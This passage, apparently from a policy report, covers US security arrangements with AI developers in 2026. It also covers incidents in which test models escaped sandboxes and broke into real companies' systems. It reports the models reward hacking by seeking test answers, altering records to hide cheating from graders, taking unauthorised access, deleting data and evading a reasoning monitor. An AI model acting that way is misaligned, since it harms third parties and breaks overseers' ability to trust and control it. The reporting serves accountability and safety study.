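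These promises concern misuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed similar commitments in a letter to the company, including one to report malicious activity. The reporting commitment does not cover an agent that does damage on its own. A broader commitment to detect and address security risks might cover one, but only if someone classed the agent as a security risk.

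The American testing arrangements go back nearly two years. Anthropic now offers agencies early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", along with staff and computing power for the testing. The agencies can then measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. The offer depends on capability, so it would not cover a new model that was more inclined to deceive its users but no better at hacking or biology.

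The tests before Fable 5's release had the same focus. American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. The British institute also runs some tests that look for alignment failure.

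Trump's executive order of 2 June added a voluntary process in which developers can offer the government a model for up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners. The government has kept the framework for this process confidential. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Reporting on the order describes a cybersecurity review, but without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether examiners also look for alignment failure or what result would delay a release.

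### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because of the model's hacking abilities, and that it would let defenders use it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

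The partners use it to search their own systems for unknown flaws. Anthropic had already found thousands this way. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including many that work in power, water and healthcare. It reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

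Glasswing cost Anthropic up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, plus whatever the company could have earned by selling the model widely. It is also a way to win customers, because many partners will have built their security work around the model by the time the credits run out. They then pay $25 per million tokens they send to the model and $125 per million it generates.

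Project Glasswing focuses on misuse, and its partners look for flaws in their own software, not in the model. Fixing a flaw also keeps out a model that tries to break in without being told to, so the project may limit the damage from an alignment failure, but it doesn't make one less likely. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for the race with China, calling the new abilities "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead".

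### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of the American partnerships that names alignment in its published terms. Trump published it on 29 September with the signatures of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

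The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor who does the same, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies should also ensure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino traces that language to the break-ins during testing that three signatories had disclosed.

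The accord is therefore weak evidence that security framing carries alignment into policy, because a run of incidents without an attacker appears to have put the subject on the table. However, security officials now supervise the result. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the first deadlines with the companies in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

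- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors have no fixed deadline. The companies choose and hire them, and will also meet to work out the safety standards themselves. This freedom matters more for alignment than for misuse. An auditor can check whether a filter blocks requests for exploits, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has a hidden goal, so a company could satisfy the accord with a weak test.

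The government has no means of enforcing the safety accord between the White House and major AI developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Those agencies can pursue a criminal who misuses a model, but they are much less useful when a model misbehaves for an honest customer.

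The signatories disagree with some of the president's allies about what comes next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord allows for later laws, but Trump still opposes them. If Sacks's view prevails, the companies' promise to monitor alignment could become a reason not to make monitoring a legal requirement.

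### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic took part in all five arrangements, and in 2026 the government twice used security powers against it. In February, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military work. Congress created such powers mainly to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems through suppliers.

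Defense One (2026) traces the designation to a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its products in autonomous weapons and surveillance; no foreign adversary was involved. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon was still interested in AI, and in May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

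Each side had a serious argument. Anthropic's position was consistent with Amodei's warning in January that even democracies might abuse AI. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change a system it depends on, especially if that supplier has already objected to some of its plans.

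Courts have reached different conclusions about two related designations. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations, but they differ greatly on why the government acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it was still in force in mid-November.

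The majority's reasoning could be bad for alignment. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model needs to be able to change the model. If the government treats that ability as a threat, suppliers have a reason to hand over models that they can no longer correct. The military could avoid this by approving each change itself, but it would then need staff who could judge whether each reported fault was real.

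### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

The second use of security powers came from the Commerce Department. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order under export-control law requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

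Anthropic complained that the order did not explain the security concern. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

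Press reports gave a more specific reason. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had told officials the day before that the models might be open to jailbreaking. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so his warning was not obviously an attempt to hurt a rival. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release and the company had declined. Another senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

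The officials' fear was reasonable in principle because, as Uren explains, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public everything that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's selected users. But Amazon's researchers had achieved much less. They had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it. If that is right, the order kept from China an ability that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, already had.

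Anthropic was defending itself, but outsiders who knew the details mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had talked to technical staff on the case and thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

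### The security executives' objection

Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It had nearly 80 signatures at first and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools from defenders while their adversaries were advancing quickly. They asked the government to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically.

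The first and last arguments are in some tension, because if other models were about as good, defenders could have switched to them. Both can be true only if Fable 5 was better than its rivals at defensive work overall but no better at the task that had alarmed officials, which is roughly what Anthropic's tests suggest. The signatories had a stronger argument about the precedent. Stamos feared that companies would conclude that "American models can't do defensive security research", since the same request can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it.

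Lawyers also questioned the order's legal basis. The Commerce Department had long advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The firm also found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

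Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration had removed a model from the market without such a process.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

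By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it admitted that the filter also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The government's own testers at CAISI tried both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. That finding is awkward for the government because the old ones had prompted its order.

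Lutnick's conditions made part of the partnership obligatory. Anthropic had to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and the department could reimpose the controls if it failed to do so. Anthropic published its wider promises on testing and intelligence sharing on the day it regained permission. It described them as a continuation of earlier work, and some of them were, but Anthropic had just been without its best product for more than two weeks and was not in a strong position to refuse.

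Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). None of the published conditions required testing for alignment in the technical sense.

OpenAI had similar but milder trouble. It showed the government its GPT-5.6 model in advance and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes the administration as in effect running a licensing system for frontier models while denying that it had one, with rules that officials seemed to invent as they went along.

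The order also did damage abroad by giving foreign customers a good reason to avoid depending on American AI. A month earlier, in May, Anthropic had asked the US government to help spread American AI around the world. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said the order was a wake-up call for any country that foreigners could cut off overnight. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Kahn reports that businesses, including American ones, began to talk more about open models, the best of which were Chinese.

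### Did the companies invite this?

One reading of these events is that developers brought them on themselves. OpenAI told Congress in May that frontier systems were "strategic assets". Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as a matter of national security. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such abilities and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 seven days later. An official who had read that statement could doubt that Anthropic had solved the problem in a week, even without disliking the company. Uren concludes that the company should stop talking about how dangerous its models are and do more of what officials ask.

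These disputes may instead have been political, in which case the government would have found a reason to act whatever language Anthropic had used. The company was already in court with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, since other developers' models had not been treated similarly. During the June dispute, the administration called a security researcher helping Anthropic a "radical Democrat", although the researcher had earlier helped the Defense Department set up a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws.

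The Pentagon case fits the political reading better. The dispute began over how Anthropic would let the military use Claude, not how dangerous Claude was, and before the company announced Mythos Preview. A developer that never mentioned China could have asked for the same limits and been refused. The California ruling is the best evidence on motive, because a court has to examine the government's reasons to find retaliation, but it isn't conclusive, because the appeals court accepted a security reason for the related designation.

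The June order is harder to explain by politics alone. OpenAI was not publicly feuding with the administration, yet it also had to limit a release. Officials say they tried persuasion first, and they lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed a filter. By contrast, the Pentagon's designation was still in force after nine months. The government apparently wanted a say over any model with strong hacking abilities. Politics may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but the reason may also be that OpenAI agreed when asked and Anthropic, according to officials, did not.

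None of this shows that the companies' language made the difference. Officials could have worried about Mythos 5 because Anthropic described it as a security matter, or because it really could break into computers. They had their own testers, and Amazon would have found the same jailbreak even if Anthropic had never used the word "security". Separating the two explanations would require two equally capable models, only one of which its developer had presented as a strategic asset. GPT-5.6 can't serve as the comparison because OpenAI uses the same language.

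If a company on good terms with the White House refused a request to delay a release and received no order, politics would look like the better explanation for what happened in June. Officials' internal messages could show whether they relied on Anthropic's own publications or on test results, and the customer's lawsuit might make some of those messages public. It would also help to know whether the department considered controls on the other models that could do what Fable 5 had done.

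If developers come to believe that candour about danger attracts controls, they will have a reason to say less, even if the belief is wrong. In September, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus still warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a smaller company might be more cautious. Silence would probably harm work on alignment more than work on misuse. Amazon could find a jailbreak from outside, and security firms can study attackers without a developer's help, but the first signs that a model is deceiving its developer are likely to appear in tests that only the developer has run.

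## When models broke into real systems without an attacker

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The models took passwords and data, much as the attackers in misuse reports do, but no one had told them to target these organisations.

These incidents are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on security framing, because they resemble the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 in many ways but involved no adversary. If developers and officials react mainly to harm rather than to enemies, they should have responded to both in much the same way. The comparison is rough because the developers were partly at fault this time, and a company that may face lawsuits has its own reasons to choose mild words.

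### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the models off the internet.

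OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the escape to 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, agents running on the two models broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

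OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplies software packages, and by the end of the month one team had noticed. In late June, agents took administrative control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed it. The company resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet the next day.

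The break-in was an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn credit for a task. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software that it could not see, found a way to copy the original, and got full credit. Some models tried to alter their own records to hide the cheating from automated graders, though OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

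OpenAI calls this "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. "Misaligned" seems right, but these conditions were more common than "outlier" implies. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI trains its models to be persistent, and the messages had been appearing for two months. OpenAI's argument about its products is stronger. In early experiments, a model's tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

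### One faulty test setup, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

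- In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and copied data from it. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository. In about an hour, 15 real systems ran the code, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security firm's database.
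- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems and, according to The Information, made changes there. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement that this was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's case became public on 18 September. In May, its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during another of Irregular's exercises, in one case by guessing passwords. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

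In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, models from different developers attacked real systems once a connection was open. The cases are better evidence about the models than about the companies' testing, because they share a cause and so do not show three independent testing failures. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, also lists 19 instances in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and a case in which China's Kimi K3 exploited a misconfigured sandbox. It includes them in a regular bulletin on cyber threats, so a security agency can report harm that involves no attacker, even though developers leave such harm out of their misuse reports.

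It is harder to establish how often this happens. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. Misuse reports don't give even a rate like this. But the rate doesn't measure how often a model attacked when it could, because most of the runs may have had no working connection. The first search also missed the records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

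### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

On 30 July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model that lets it act.) It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, where attacking was their assigned task. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational security failure and two alignment problems. By 9 September, Anthropic was calling the behaviour misaligned and saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

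Several experiments led to this change. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence left no doubt. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. It calls the other problem recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task.

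The reruns also cast doubt on the most reassuring finding from July, that Anthropic's newest model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic had taken this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. When researchers reran the incident, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck.

There is still some evidence of improvement. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

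Anthropic also qualified its finding, saying that the models did not pursue a goal beyond the exercise, work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The evaluation organisation METR agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

Some observers suspected marketing, as they had with the espionage report. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta's mocking paraphrase of the July post: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Mehta had a point about July, since Anthropic ended that post by listing ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's. Marketing is a less plausible motive for September, when Anthropic withdrew an explanation that had put much of the blame on a test setup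 and replaced it with one that blamed its own product. A company is unlikely to do that for publicity, although the new diagnosis did support the slower development that Anthropic had begun to request.

### How the companies disclosed the incidents

The four companies differed far more in how they disclosed these incidents than in how they disclose misuse:

| Developer | How it discloses misuse | How it disclosed the break-ins | Delay after learning of them | First explanation |
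|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Regular reports | A post filed under "Security", then a technical report | Two days | A "security incident" |
| Anthropic | Regular reports from its Threat Intelligence team | Three posts, the last with a transcript of the worst case | Six days for the first three | Mainly an operational failure |
| Meta | Reports on covert influence operations on its social networks | A spokesperson's statement, after a press report | About a week | A "misconfiguration" by Irregular |
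| Google | Regular reports from its Threat Intelligence Group | A security executive's statement, after a press report | About seven weeks | Problems with its partner's testing process |

Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents much faster, but they had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic had begun notifying victims, who could have gone to the press. Misuse cases also take longer to investigate because the company has to work out who was responsible.

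The two companies also gave outsiders more evidence to check. OpenAI published a dated timeline and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, whereas the evidence for its misuse cases is mostly in conversations that only Anthropic holds. An incident without an attacker is easier to disclose because it involves no customer's private messages and no spy who could learn from the details. This makes it harder to excuse Google's silence about what Gemini had done on its own, which the company confirmed only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, even though its threat intelligence group writes at length about how hackers use Gemini.

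In misuse reports, companies attribute an operation to a person or group. Here, Meta and Google pointed to Irregular. Irregular acknowledged problems "on our end" and said it had fixed them, but a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Problems with the setup explain how a model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked a real company.

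OpenAI's technical report has about two pages of lessons for security and six for alignment. The security lessons come first and include a warning that "threat actors" will adopt groups of cooperating agents like the ones in the incident. The warning is reasonable, but it introduces an adversary into the lessons from an incident that had no attacker. In the July post, OpenAI also encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models, much as Anthropic had used the espionage report to recommend AI for cyber defence.

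OpenAI made no request to government in its first account, and none of the ten sections of its technical report deals with policy. Anthropic asked for nothing in July. On 31 August it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", meaning a way for developers to slow down together, and repeated the request on 9 September. It based the request on the difficulty of alignment research and cited no hostile state. It published its long misuse report the next day, with separate requests about trusted access and data retention.

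Anthropic also promised a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing findings about model behaviour separately from its system cards, the documents that accompany each new model. Its report on the espionage campaign came from "a dedicated team" that investigates misuse. The company may now have a similar arrangement for alignment failures, more than a year after its first misuse report.

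### What members of Congress asked

On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, sent the first congressional letter about the incidents, asking Sam Altman for a briefing. They expressed concern that OpenAI's models had overcome their controls and that the company had failed to notice in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They then discussed the limits of guardrails against "the misuse of AI models", including that guardrails can stop defenders from using those models. They did not ask why the models cheated or use the term "national security".

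Later letters from Democrats went further. On 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that such behaviour could threaten "the safety and security of all Americans". She called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. She also asked what Meta does to detect models that copy their own weights or resist shutdown, and requested the results of those tests for the model involved.

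On 10 August, Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats, including Ramirez, wrote to Altman that the Hugging Face incident could have "serious implications for America's national security" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked 23 questions, including whether any model had tried to undermine OpenAI's ability to control or oversee later models, and how OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards against misalignment. They accused the company of omitting those safeguards from a model released in February. They also wanted hearings, an investigation and the release of the incident's logs.

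Neither of these letters mentions China. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, they are risk-based rather than threat-based. They show that legislators can treat a model's own behaviour as a matter of national security without stories about foreign spies, so they are not evidence that such stories help alignment.

Blunt Rochester exaggerated when she described a "pattern of malicious behavior" and models that escaped several sandboxes. OpenAI's models did break out of one, but Irregular had said the day before her letter that Meta's case involved no sandbox escape, and Anthropic's models had found an open connection. Her account makes the models sound more like enemies than the evidence supports. This could mislead legislators about the remedy, since a model that cheats because its training rewarded cheating needs different training, and stronger sandboxes would only limit the damage.

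Dozens of advocacy groups cited both misuse and alignment failure in arguing that Congress should make safety rules binding. Their letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), points to the break-in and to an earlier cyber campaign in which attackers used Claude. The groups appear to mean Anthropic's espionage case, but they call it the "GTIG" campaign. GTIG is Google's threat intelligence team, and Anthropic's name for the attackers was GTG-1002. Despite the mistake, the letter shows how a misuse report can support a case for rules that also cover alignment.

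### Trump's answer

On 21 September, Trump responded on Truth Social to the growing calls for regulation. He compared the fear that AI would kill people to warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he would keep it ahead. CyberScoop reports that he left it to the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies to "rein things in if we have to".

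China had nothing to do with the break-ins that prompted those calls, so this is the clearest case of someone using the race with China to argue against responding to an alignment failure. It is less clear that the race changed Trump's mind. He had already revoked Biden's reporting rules and suggested that good leadership was the only regulation AI needed. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would oppose new rules even if China had no AI industry. CyberScoop also quotes David Sacks on the need to win the race, but he said this in a Politico interview published on 1 May, before any of the incidents became public.

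Eight days after his post, Trump published the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to monitor their models' alignment. He was evidently willing to have companies deal with the problem voluntarily, even while citing China as a reason not to regulate them.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison quotes its single request, that the US government "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development". The employees worried that AI was speeding up its own development while competition kept companies from slowing down.

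SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also notes that senior executives signed.

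Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn's figures for each company's staff:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its DeepMind laboratory | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares understate support among the people who build the models, since the totals probably include many employees in sales and other departments, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior staff. The Hugging Face incident's contribution is also uncertain. Collecting more than a thousand names takes time, so the organisers had probably started before OpenAI's disclosure.

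The statement differs from the companies' usual security arguments, in which a lead over China comes first and caution may follow. An international effort would probably have to include China. But the signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI and describes a shared belief that no laboratory can risk stopping by itself. This supports the view that competition among American companies matters at least as much as competition with China.

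### Attention inside companies and attention in Washington

Alignment got more attention inside the companies after July. Anthropic paused its outside partners' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. OpenAI accepted tighter controls "at the cost of research velocity". It also extended its monitoring for misalignment to models its own staff use, which required substantial computing power, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

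Some of this work had begun before the incidents, so they increased attention that already existed. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises.

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back.

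Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another model from the same family had created an administrator credential for itself in a separate test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards but withheld a model that had failed alignment tests. In June, by contrast, the US government had forced Fable 5 off the market because of its hacking abilities and then published no condition about alignment.

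In Washington, the change was smaller. Anthropic had known about the three incidents since 24 July. On 27 July, it notified the companies its models had attacked, and Amodei's statement ranking authoritarian governments above alignment problems appeared the same day. By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its policy position and was publicly asking for coordinated pacing. OpenAI does not appear to have changed its position in the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI laboratories were asking for an exemption from liability, though he did not name any. If he was right, some companies were spending more on alignment while trying to reduce what they would owe if it failed.

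### Which predictions came true

Both sets of predictions about security framing were partly right, but about different people. Ogles and Ramirez nearly treated the incidents as ordinary cybersecurity failures, and Trump cited China as a reason not to regulate, in line with the crowding-out argument. Blunt Rochester wanted testing and disclosure rules to cover what models do by themselves, in line with the opposing argument, and Casar's group wanted federal guardrails. But Trump has the most power over federal policy, and those legislators could only ask questions.

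The incidents supported one premise of the opposing argument, that tools for preventing misuse also work against alignment failure. Anthropic found that the filters it had built to stop hackers from using Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own product safeguards. Both companies had switched these safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Human attackers had also got past Claude's safeguards in 2025, partly by claiming they were only running tests.

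Party affiliation explains the officials' reactions about as well as security framing does. Democrats who already wanted regulation used the incidents to ask for more, and a president who already opposed regulation cited China. An official whose response went against an earlier position would best separate the two explanations. Ogles, a Republican who signed a letter criticising an American AI company, comes closest, but he asked for a briefing and proposed no rule.

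## What developers ask for in filings and draft laws

Companies and officials reacted to the break-ins within weeks, often under pressure. Policy filings and draft laws take longer to write and set out what a company wants government to do. Their requests are a better measure of a company's attention than the dangers they mention, because a company can describe a danger without requesting anything about it. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told a Senate committee that the full potential of advanced AI "won't be realized unless it's safe". He described OpenAI's own testing but made no request about safety.

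### A rule for coding requests

A request here is an action that a company asks government to take or require, if the company gives it a heading or bullet point of its own. The code depends on whom or what the measure would test, watch, restrict or defend against, going by the company's own wording:

- **Adversaries:** hostile states, criminals or other people who might attack with a model, misuse it, steal it or copy it
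- **Alignment failure:** the model's own behaviour
- **Both:** the wording covers the two dangers together
- **Neither:** anything else, such as electricity supply or government purchasing

The reason a company gives for a request does not affect how the request is coded. In OpenAI's response to the 2025 consultation on the AI Action Plan, Lehane (2025) called the right to train on copyrighted work "a matter of national security", arguing that Chinese developers would use the material anyway. This request falls into neither category because it would change copyright policy.

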